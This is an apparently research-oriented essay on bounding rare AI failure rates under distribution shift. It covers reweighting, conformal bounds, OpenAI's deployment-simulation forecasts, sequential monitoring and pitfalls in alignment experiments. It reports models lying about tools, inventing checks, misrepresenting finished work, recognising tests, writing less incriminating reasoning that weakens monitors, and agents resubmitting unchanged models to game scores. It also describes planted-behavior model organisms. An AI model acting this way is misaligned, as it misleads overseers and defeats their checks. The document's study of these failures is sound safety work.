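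The derivation also requires e(x) to be the same in the test and in use, so x has to include everything that affects the model's behavior, such as its instructions, its tools and the project's files. For a long session, x can be the whole starting situation, including the user, and e(x) then averages over the ways the session could go.

### A 1% shift and a thousandfold increase

Testers often describe a shift by a single number for its overall size. One such number is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event:

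TV = max over events B of |P(B) − Q(B)|.

A failure is one such event, so Q(failure) ≤ P(failure) + TV. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) uses this inequality to bound how often a detector of AI-written text would wrongly flag human authors after the documents it receives change. For the coding assistant, a distance of 0.01 gives a bound of about 1%, nearly all of it from the shift.

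A shift of this size would barely change ordinary performance figures. If the assistant completes 80% of tasks on P, it completes between 79% and 81% on Q. But if the shift replaces 1% of sessions with ones in which the assistant always invents a check, its failure rate rises from 0.001% to about 1%, roughly a thousandfold increase.

Larger shifts occur even when researchers try to avoid them. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes how other researchers tried to recreate the test sets of two well-known image collections by following the original procedures. Published models made 50% to 100% more errors on the new sets.

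Another measure of overall size is the chi-square divergence, which is the variance of the density ratio under P:

χ² = Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)².

Writing p for P(failure), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Q(failure) ≤ p + √(χ² · p(1 − p)).

With χ² at 1 and p at 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 0.3%. A shift can reach it by making every failing input about 317 times as common while hardly changing the rest. Cauchois and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for the worst case. The bound applies only when ν is zero, because χ² is infinite if Q produces any inputs that P can't.

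The table shows how each bound responds to a hundred times as much testing.

| What the tester knows about the shift | Bound in use if P(failure) ≤ 10⁻⁵ | Bound in use if P(failure) ≤ 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| W = 50, no new inputs | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| W = 50, ν = 0.2% | 0.25% | 0.2005% |
| χ² = 1, no new inputs | 0.32% | 0.03% |
| TV = 0.01 | 1.001% | 1.00001% |

More testing on the test distribution P helps most when the tester has a limit on the density ratio and can rule out new inputs. It hardly helps when the tester knows only the total variation distance. If that distance is 1%, for example, the failure rate in deployment could be 1 percentage point higher than on P, however low the rate on P is.

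### Reweighting the test to match deployment

A tester who knows how the inputs will change, and not only by how much, can weight each test result in proportion to its density ratio. This is importance sampling, with the test distribution as the proposal and the deployment distribution Q as the target.

In the assistant's full claim, a third of the script's projects had slow test suites. Suppose that 90% of projects in use have them, and that slow projects are otherwise the same in testing and in use, as are fast projects. Each session on a slow project then has a weight of 0.9 ÷ (1/3), or 2.7, and each session on a fast project has a weight of 0.1 ÷ (2/3), or 0.15. If 3,000 test sessions included two failures on slow projects and one on a fast project, the plain estimate of the failure rate would be 0.1%, and the reweighted estimate would be (2 × 2.7 + 0.15) ÷ 3,000, or 0.185%.

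Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it depends mostly on the sessions with large weights. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of test i. In the example, 3,000 sessions are worth about 1,200. For large samples, the formula is close to n/(1 + χ²), so a shift with a chi-square divergence of 1 costs about half the sample if the tester knows the ratios. The worst-case bound for a shift of the same size was over 300 times the original because it had to allow for the shift falling on the failures.

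The effective sample size indicates precision but doesn't by itself provide a guarantee. If no test fails, the reweighted estimate is zero whatever the weights. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) obtain a proper bound by discarding some of the results at random. They keep each test with probability w/b, where w is its density ratio and b is the largest ratio. The remaining tests are independent draws from Q, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies. In the example, this keeps every slow session and one fast session in 18, or about 1,100 of the 3,000. If none of those failed and the judge is perfect, the failure rate in use is at most 0.27%, with 95% confidence. Multiplying the original 0.1% bound by the largest ratio, 2.7, gives the same answer. Discarding gives a tighter bound than multiplying when the failures were on inputs that are rarer in use,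 because it removes most of those failures.

Like importance sampling, reweighting has a support condition, which in this setting is usually called overlap. The test must cover every kind of input that occurs in deployment. If the test has no results for a programming language, reweighting the other results can't fill that gap.

Reweighting also requires the density ratios. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) simplifies the problem by reweighting scores by task profile, assuming that tasks with the same profile give the same average results in the test and in use. Without such categories, a tester can train a classifier to tell test inputs from real ones and convert its odds into density ratios. But a sample of 5,000 test inputs will probably contain no example of a type that makes up one in 10,000, so the classifier has little data on the rare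 inputs that may matter most.

Mistakes in the ratios don't shrink as the number of tests grows. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) therefore treats the bias from estimating the ratios separately from ordinary sampling error. Capping the largest weights makes an estimate steadier, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that it generally adds bias. For rare failures, the cap could remove most of the weight from the inputs that cause them. Park and colleagues instead put a confidence interval around each ratio and use the least favorable values within those intervals. Their guarantee then also depends on the intervals being right, which they justify by assuming that the distributions are smooth.

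### Conformal methods and worst-case bounds

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The standard method assumes that past and future cases are interchangeable, so if the inputs change, the sets may leave out the right answer more often than intended.

Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the relationship between inputs and answers the same. They weight past errors by the density ratio, which is how likely each input is after the shift relative to before it. In 5,000 trials on measurements of aircraft-wing noise, the standard method's intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting by the true ratios raised the second figure to 90.8%, though results varied more from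 trial to trial.

The method assumes overlap and an unchanged relationship between inputs and answers. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the tester must also know the ratio exactly or approximate it closely, and that the ratio depends on many variables. The 90% is an average over possible samples of past data, so coverage for a particular sample can be below 90%. Park and colleagues' version adds a separate confidence level to account for an unlucky sample, as the guarantees for the coding assistant do.

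The assumption that the relationship between inputs and failures stays the same is easier to defend for a fixed language model than in most applications. It holds as long as x is a complete description of the situation and nobody changes the model or the judge. If the tester records only the user's request, however, a slower network could change how often the assistant skips tests while the recorded inputs look the same. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) concludes that labeled results from deployment are needed to detect changes that unlabeled inputs can't reveal.

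Worst-case methods, also called distributionally robust methods, bound the failure rate for every distribution within a chosen radius of P, under a chosen measure of distance, so they don't need individual ratios. Cauchois and colleagues do this for a family of measures that includes chi-square, while *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) uses the Hellinger distance and needs no access to the model's internals. The tests supply the failure rate on P but not the radius. Cauchois and colleagues call choosing the radius a longstanding problem and describe their own way of estimating a plausible one as heuristic. A claim that the failure rate is at most 0.3% "for any shift up to χ² = 1" can be correct without establishing that the real shift will be that small.

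*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows in a large simulation how much the assumptions matter. The systems studied had to answer at least a set share of users' questions and get at most a set share of those answers wrong. With exact density ratios, the paper's method certified a system in 583 of 1,024 settings. With ratios estimated under a strict model of the shift, it certified one in 8 settings. Neither version issued a false certificate. A worst-case method certified none, and weighted conformal prediction, which isn't guaranteed to meet both limits, clearly broke them in 40 settings. When the researchers moved from one real collection of questions to another, built from news articles, their method certified nothing.

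### Why the tester has to assume a link

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) studies classifiers trained on one distribution and used on another. Its simplest bound on the error on the second distribution is the sum of the error on the first, the distance between the two input distributions, and the difference between the rules that determine the right answers. The paper defines this distance as twice the total variation, and points out that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

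They therefore replaced it with a narrower distance that counts only differences a limited class of rules can detect. Applied to the coding assistant, the class might contain simple rules for predicting when it invents a check, including the rule "never". The bound becomes

Q(failure) ≤ P(failure) + ½d + sampling error + λ,

where d is the narrower distance, estimated from unlabeled inputs. The last term, λ (lambda), is the combined error, on P and Q, of the rule in the class that best predicts the assistant's failures on both.

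The sampling error alone makes this bound useless for rare failures. For a very simple class, with a complexity (VC dimension) of 10, a million inputs from each distribution would still leave a sampling error of about 7 percentage points. Reducing that error to 10⁻⁵ would take about 100 trillion inputs from each. Nobody can measure λ, either, without knowing where the assistant fails on Q. If a trigger that P never produces causes failures in use, and no rule in the class captures it, λ will be large and the test results won't reveal that. Ben-David and colleagues say that an absolute bound would need a stronger assumption, such as a specific relationship between the two distributions.

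In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) considered a learner with labeled examples from P but only unlabeled ones from Q. They proved that even under covariate shift, and even if some classifier does well on both distributions, the learner isn't guaranteed to succeed unless the input distributions are also similar. They also found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other. These theorems concern training a classifier, so they don't invalidate a reweighted failure rate for a fixed model when the distributions overlap and the ratios are exact. But they show that a tester can't justify those conditions from the test data alone.

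### What a developer can know before release

Whether a developer can estimate W and ν before release depends on what will change. The easiest case is a different mix of familiar requests, which Park and colleagues call a rate shift. A developer can sort an earlier model's traffic into categories and compare each category's share of that traffic with its share of the test. If none of 1,500 randomly chosen sessions falls outside what the script can produce, ν is at most 0.2%, with 95% confidence. This check doesn't require judging the responses, but showing that ν is at most 10⁻⁵ would still take about 300,000 sessions.

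These estimates describe the past, and they miss changes within a category. A category could become twice as common while one large customer's project within it becomes a thousand times as common. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that natural changes in users' prompts were associated with worse performance after release.

The developer can also limit W through the design of the test. If half of the test tasks have slow suites and half have fast ones, neither type can be more than twice as common in use as in the test, so 3,000 clean sessions give a bound of 0.2% for every possible mix of the two. With ten equally common categories, W is at most 10 and the bound is 1%. Wu and Hilton's proposal extends this approach by making P wide enough to cover every possible input, but W can then be very large. If some inputs are a million times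 rarer in the test than in use, guaranteeing a rate of at most 10⁻⁵ in use requires a rate of at most 10⁻¹¹ on P, which takes about 300 billion clean tests to show.

New tools and powers are harder to allow for. If the test never let the assistant release code and the company now permits it in every session, every session is new and ν is 1. If the company permits it in 5% of sessions, ν is 5%. The developer knows ν in advance because it decides how often to grant the power, but the resulting bound is too weak to be useful. The developer can fix this by adding the new power to P, in a safe imitation if necessary, and restarting the count.

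Simulating deployment can introduce a shift of its own. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that its largest errors came more from differences between the simulated and real environments than from changes in how conversations began. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

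Users who hunt for failures make Q depend on the model's weaknesses. Suppose someone publishes a request that always makes the assistant falsely claim it ran a check, and one session in 1,000 uses it. If the request has probability 10⁻³⁰ under P, its density ratio is 10²⁷ and the bound is worthless. Nobody could have estimated this ratio from traffic recorded before the request was found. Standard methods for covariate shift don't cover this case either, because they assume the deployment distribution is fixed in advance, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains. Mandap and colleagues give the same warning about people who query a detector before choosing which document to submit.

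A developer may be able to estimate the share of sessions that come from such users, perhaps by looking at abuse of earlier models. Counting all of those sessions as failures adds their share to the bound. If the share is 0.5%, more testing on ordinary requests can't bring the bound below 0.5%.

W and ν describe only the inputs, so they don't account for changes to the model itself. Even if customers sent exactly the same requests as before (W = 1 and ν = 0), an updated assistant could fail far more often. Applying the old bound to the new version therefore requires a limit on how much the behavior has changed. If the two versions would give different reports in at most 0.1% of sessions, the failure rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. But showing this takes about 3,000 paired sessions with no difference, as many as a new test with the same precision would need.

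Even a change of instructions can make a bound fail. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, set to keep the error rate below 10%. With the same threshold, the error rate was 7.8% under a more formal prompt but 20.3% under a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step. Resetting the threshold with examples from the step-by-step prompt lowered the rate to 6.7%.

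## Forecasts checked against real use

Before release, a developer can only estimate how far real use will differ from the test, but later it can compare its forecast with what happened. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a large trial of this at OpenAI, in which researchers forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave and then measured how often they did.

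### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, deployment simulation, reuses conversations that people had with the previous model.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet, and add any to the list.
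4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehavior. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, follows them to label the replies.
5. Record the share of replies that show each kind of misbehavior. These shares are the forecasts.
6. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare.

The old openings are the test distribution P, and the conversations people later have with the new model are the deployment distribution Q. The researchers simulated only one reply per conversation because simulating several hadn't noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments.

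The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, business accounts, outside developers' applications, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The main results therefore describe ordinary chat, not the long coding sessions in which an assistant is most likely to invent a check.

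They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior for GPT-5.4. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine included "lying about tools" (misstating a tool's output or inventing results), which is the category closest to an invented check.

### Three hypotheses and two revisions

The researchers preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4, meaning that they filed them before looking at the outcomes:

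- The forecasts would beat a simple rule that each rate stays the same as for the previous model.
- They would beat estimates based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.
- No new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

If K of N real replies showed a behavior, a forecast p received the score −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N. A lower score means the forecast gave the outcome a higher probability. The table gives the p-value for each comparison, which is the chance of a result at least this favorable to the forecasts if they were no better than the alternative.

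| Version of the forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

No version supports the first hypothesis, and the only forecasts made entirely before release don't support the second either. The April version used a more realistic simulation. The researchers then found an error that had weakened the challenging-prompts estimates and a mistyped rate that had favored their own method. They say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation.

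For the third hypothesis, they searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehavior. A behavior just above the threshold would appear 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviors, the chance that at least one appeared fewer than ten times would be at most 5%. This amounts to a guarantee if the search finds every new kind of misbehavior that appears at least ten times. The main evidence that it does is an earlier case, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 did arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as if it had run a search. A later check simulated GPT-5.1's release, and the same kind of search found the behavior.

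### How close the forecasts came

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. Among the kinds of disallowed content that both methods cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the prompts gave no direction because they produced no failures from either model. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right in eight cases and the prompts in nine. Across all the behaviors the researchers tracked, including those the prompts don't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

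OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of the rates themselves were off by a median factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of a behavior and a release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast will correlate strongly because some behaviors are over 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

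The table shows five of the 20 behaviors, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 281.2 | 259.1 | 256.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. The wrong forecasts for calculator hacking and fabricated facts hurt the overall score more than the correct one for lying about tools helped it, which largely explains why the first hypothesis failed.

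The nine largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates, the more dangerous kind for a safety forecast. A developer could multiply each forecast by a safety margin based on past errors, as in conformal prediction. If a new behavior is interchangeable with these 20, its forecast has a 20 in 21 chance (95%) of being no further below the true rate than the worst of theirs. The worst was too low by a factor of 21, so that is the 95% margin. The second-worst underestimate gives a 90% margin of about 3.5. These margins may not hold for the next release, because a fault in the simulation could affect many behaviors at once.

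### Two sources of error

The researchers separated the effect of changing conversations from that of an unrealistic simulation. They wrote r(5.4→5.2) for GPT-5.4's failure rate when it continues conversations from GPT-5.2, and r(5.4→5.4) for its rate when it continues its own. With r(5.4) as the rate in real use,

forecast / actual rate = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

In the first bracket, only the openings differ. In the second, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the simulated environment. The errors in the two brackets can partly cancel each other.

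The environment caused most of the largest errors, and changes in conversations accounted for at most a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, that leaves a factor of at least eight for the environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through different software from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed. The density-ratio bound doesn't cover this kind of error because it assumes that the same input is equally likely to cause a failure in the test and in use.

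Changes in conversations still affect failure rates. For the typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may have contributed to the variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, and now think the most recent ones might give better forecasts.

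### Whether the model could tell

One advantage of old conversations is that they rarely look like tests. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked, in a separate session, whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations. The signs of a test were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

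A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will monitor or grade it. They found this in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. The model explicitly stated that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the alignment-test samples. On all three measures, the simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

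These results make it much less likely that the model behaved well only because it recognized a test. They don't rule that out for rare failures, because the detector checked for signs of ordinary tests. A different detector might find subtler differences between a replayed conversation and a live one.

### Coding agents and later releases

Coding sessions are harder to replay because the model reads files, runs programs and contacts other services. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the researchers want to forecast, so they had another language model simulate the tools. This second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

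They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw one real and one simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions in this simulated environment, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real sessions.

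OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives new forecasts, including one of about 30% fewer cases of misrepresenting finished work for GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. It doesn't score the forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had since changed the simulation so much that it didn't consider a fair comparison feasible. To avoid this problem, a developer has to keep the old measuring procedure running until the outcomes are known.

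The card does include a looser check, which compares a simulation of employees' coding sessions with monitoring of real use inside OpenAI. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, and the monitoring showed a rise of similar size. Some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which probably made the forecast easier. In one of the real incidents, the model wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not.

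OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on the same 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 seriously objectionable actions by GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). If the tasks are independent and the monitor catches every case, we can say with 95% confidence that GPT-6 Astra's rate on tasks like these is at most 0.084%.

This simulation was less convincing to the model. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. Several different models had produced the original sessions, so OpenAI puts more weight on the judge, which mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. On tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. But those tasks may still include some where a model suspected an evaluation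 without writing it down.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers repeated the ChatGPT simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the simulation used recent private conversations. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

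In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and 19 behaviors. They found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Their WildChat sample also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which no earlier model had shown, at a rate similar to that in real use.

The estimates were much worse for six behaviors that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest, though a few extreme errors may account for much of that difference. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. An auditor could use WildChat to roughly check forecasts about ordinary chat, but would learn little about how often a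 coding assistant claims to have run checks it never ran.

### Failures too rare to forecast

OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The researchers suggest importance sampling for such failures. Another option is to extrapolate from the riskiest queries, as Jones and colleagues do, but both methods can miss a failure with an unrelated trigger.

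If the new model can make purchases and the old one couldn't, replaying more old conversations would help little, because few of them will lead up to a purchase. The researchers warn that their results don't show that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

### Bounds that hold at every look

Some failures will therefore appear only after release, so the developer has to keep measuring. Suppose it reviews a random sample of finished sessions every day and recalculates the ordinary 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being lower than the true rate, but if the reviews go on indefinitely, at least one bound will almost certainly be too low.

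A simple remedy is to divide the 5% risk among the looks. If look number k gets 5%/(k(k + 1)), the shares never add up to more than 5%. The tenth look gets 0.045%, so its bound after n sessions without a failure is about 7.7/n instead of 3.0/n.

Another method lets the developer check the results after every session. To show that the failure rate is below p₀, the developer chooses a lower rate p₁ and keeps a score that starts at 1. Each clean session multiplies the score by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), which is slightly more than 1, and each failure multiplies it by p₁/p₀. If the true rate is p₀ or higher, the score doesn't grow on average, and a theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore claim a rate below p₀, with 95% confidence, as soon as the score reaches 20.

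With p₀ at 10⁻³ and p₁ at 10⁻⁴, this takes about 3,330 sessions without a failure, compared with 2,995 in a test of fixed length. If one session fails, it takes about 5,900 sessions instead of 4,742. In return, the developer can stop or continue at any time without invalidating the claim. Running the same calculation for many values of p₀ at once gives an upper bound on the failure rate that is valid every time the developer checks the results.

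### Detecting a rise in risk

That bound assumes a constant failure rate. If the assistant behaves well for a year and a software update then makes it invent checks, the old sessions will keep the bound low.

To detect a rise, the developer can reverse the score by setting p₀ to the accepted failure rate and p₁ to a rate high enough to cause concern, so that each failure raises the score. Suppose p₀ is 10⁻⁴, p₁ is 10⁻³, and the developer reviews 10,000 sessions a day. After a month at the accepted rate, the score would be so low that if the failure rate then rose tenfold, the score would take about 15 days to reach 20.

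The statistician E. S. Page published the standard solution, known as CUSUM, in 1954. Whenever the score falls below 1, the developer resets it to 1, so a good record can't delay the alarm. Because the score restarts so often, the alarm needs a higher threshold. With a threshold of ten million, if misbehavior stays at the accepted rate, false alarms come at least ten million sessions apart on average, or about 1,000 days. If the misbehavior rate rises tenfold, the alarm takes about 11,500 sessions to go off, a little over a day.

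A score tuned to a tenfold rise is poor at detecting smaller ones. In this example, the score tends to fall unless the rate rises about fourfold. To detect smaller rises, the developer would need a second score, which would respond more slowly. An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. The model may have changed, users may have brought harder projects, or one user may have run the same failing request a hundred times.

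### Failures nobody notices

All these methods count only the failures that the judge catches. If it always catches 80% of them, a tenfold rise in failures still produces a tenfold rise in flags. But the flags can hide a rise if the judge gets worse as the model changes. Suppose failures rise from 10 to 100 per 100,000 sessions while the share that the judge catches falls from 80% to 8%. The judge flags eight per 100,000 before and after, so no test that uses only the flags can detect the rise.

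Comparing forecasts with outcomes doesn't expose this problem either, because OpenAI's researchers used the same graders before and after release. If a grader missed half the cases of lying about tools both times, the forecast and the measured rate could match even though both were half the true rate.

Judges may be getting worse at catching some failures. OpenAI's graders and monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating. OpenAI also warns that its monitor for Astra may miss misbehavior, and that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. A developer should therefore recheck its judge with planted failures for each new model.

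Some failures are also discovered late, as when a customer finds months afterwards that a test never ran. If half of all failures take more than a month to be discovered, the latest month will always look at least twice as safe as it was. To see whether the risk is rising, the developer should compare months after the same delay, for example by counting the failures known 30 days after each month ended.

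## Using the guarantee as a pass mark in alignment research

Alignment researchers also use failure rates to decide whether an experiment worked, such as an attempt to train the coding assistant to report its work honestly. Anyone with the model, the script and the judge can test the claim that the assistant falsely reports running a check in at most one session in 1,000 from this script, whereas nobody can test the claim that it is honest.

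### Results that a program can grade

Checkable results matter even more when AI systems do the research, because the systems produce more work than people can read. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes copies of Claude looking for ways to train a strong model with a weaker model as its teacher. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak teacher's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. Anthropic points out that most alignment research today can't be graded by outcome. But the score covered only the test task, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain vanished in production.

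*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage research are likely to produce convincing work with undetected systematic errors. It also argues that it is hard to supervise the task of working out what a result on a proxy implies about alignment. A bound on a failure rate is such a proxy. A program can verify the bound, but someone still has to decide what it implies about alignment.

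### What the label on a planted behavior certifies

Researchers who want to confirm that they have planted a behavior in a model need a lower bound on its rate instead of an upper one. If the model shows the behavior in all 50 scenarios drawn at random from some source, they can be 95% confident that it would do so in at least 94% of scenarios from that source.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines each of its planted behaviors by a distribution of prompts and a rule that marks each response as misaligned or not. A label based on this definition certifies only how often the behavior appears on those prompts, not that the model has a broad trait such as flattery or disloyalty.

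The 56 models in AuditBench illustrate the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues verified each model on 50 scenarios from the same automated pipeline that had written sample conversations for training, and every model had trained on at least 1,000 of those conversations. For the test, the researchers asked the pipeline only for situations in which the behavior should appear. One behavior was to give Anthropic researchers nothing but positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. A model that praised everybody would have passed this test. Other evidence came from an automated investigator, which found the favoritism by comparing how two of these models treated people from different AI companies.

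In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) say that a high rate of the behavior when the trigger is present is necessary but not sufficient to show that a bias was planted correctly. The rate should also be low on matching prompts without the trigger. They trained medical models to have biases, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, and tested them on sets of questions that differed only in whether the trigger was present.

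Two models can show a behavior at the same rate and otherwise be very different. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of a model that both showed a planted quirk 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other kept repeating itself. Such damage can affect conclusions about auditing tools. Across 19 models with planted quirks, a tool that reads a model's intermediate guesses at the next word tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

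Sheshadri and colleagues found a side effect that scoring the planted behavior would not detect. Some of their models finished a reply and then invented the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of 11,060 transcripts, almost all from models trained with one of the two methods for preventing confessions. The cause was an error in the training data, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

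### Choosing a winner from 1,000 candidates

Suppose researchers train 1,000 candidate versions of the coding assistant, each of which invents a check in one session in 1,000, and test each on 3,000 random sessions. Each candidate has a 0.999^3000, or about 5%, chance of finishing without a failure, so about 50 pass. Each of the 50 seems to have a failure rate below 10⁻³ by the zero-failure formula, but all 1,000 candidates have the same failure rate of 10⁻³.

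The true rate in this example is right at the limit, so the bound is only slightly wrong. Worse models can also pass. If all 1,000 candidates failed twice as often, two or three would still pass on average.

The standard correction divides the 5% risk among the candidates. Each then has a risk of 0.005%, and the bound after 3,000 clean sessions is

ln(1,000/0.05) / 3,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻³.

This bound holds for all 1,000 candidates at once, even if they share the same test inputs, because the chance of at least one false bound can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. Restoring the bound to 10⁻³ takes about 9,900 clean sessions per candidate instead of 3,000, and with a million candidates it would take about 16,800. The number of sessions needed per candidate therefore grows slowly with the number of candidates, but the researchers have to count every version they tested, including the ones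 they threw away.

They could instead pick one of the 50 and test it on 3,000 fresh sessions. If it never misbehaved, the result would support the 10⁻³ bound without any correction. But if they retested all 50 and kept whichever passed, two or three would probably pass again by luck.

AI agents doing research have also retested unchanged models in the hope of a better score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to fix ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models. They warn that the best score is biased upward because it is the highest of about 150 noisy ones. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, which one agent described in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If an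 agent could keep resubmitting the same model to the coding assistant's test, a model that fails once in 1,000 sessions would have a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14 tries.

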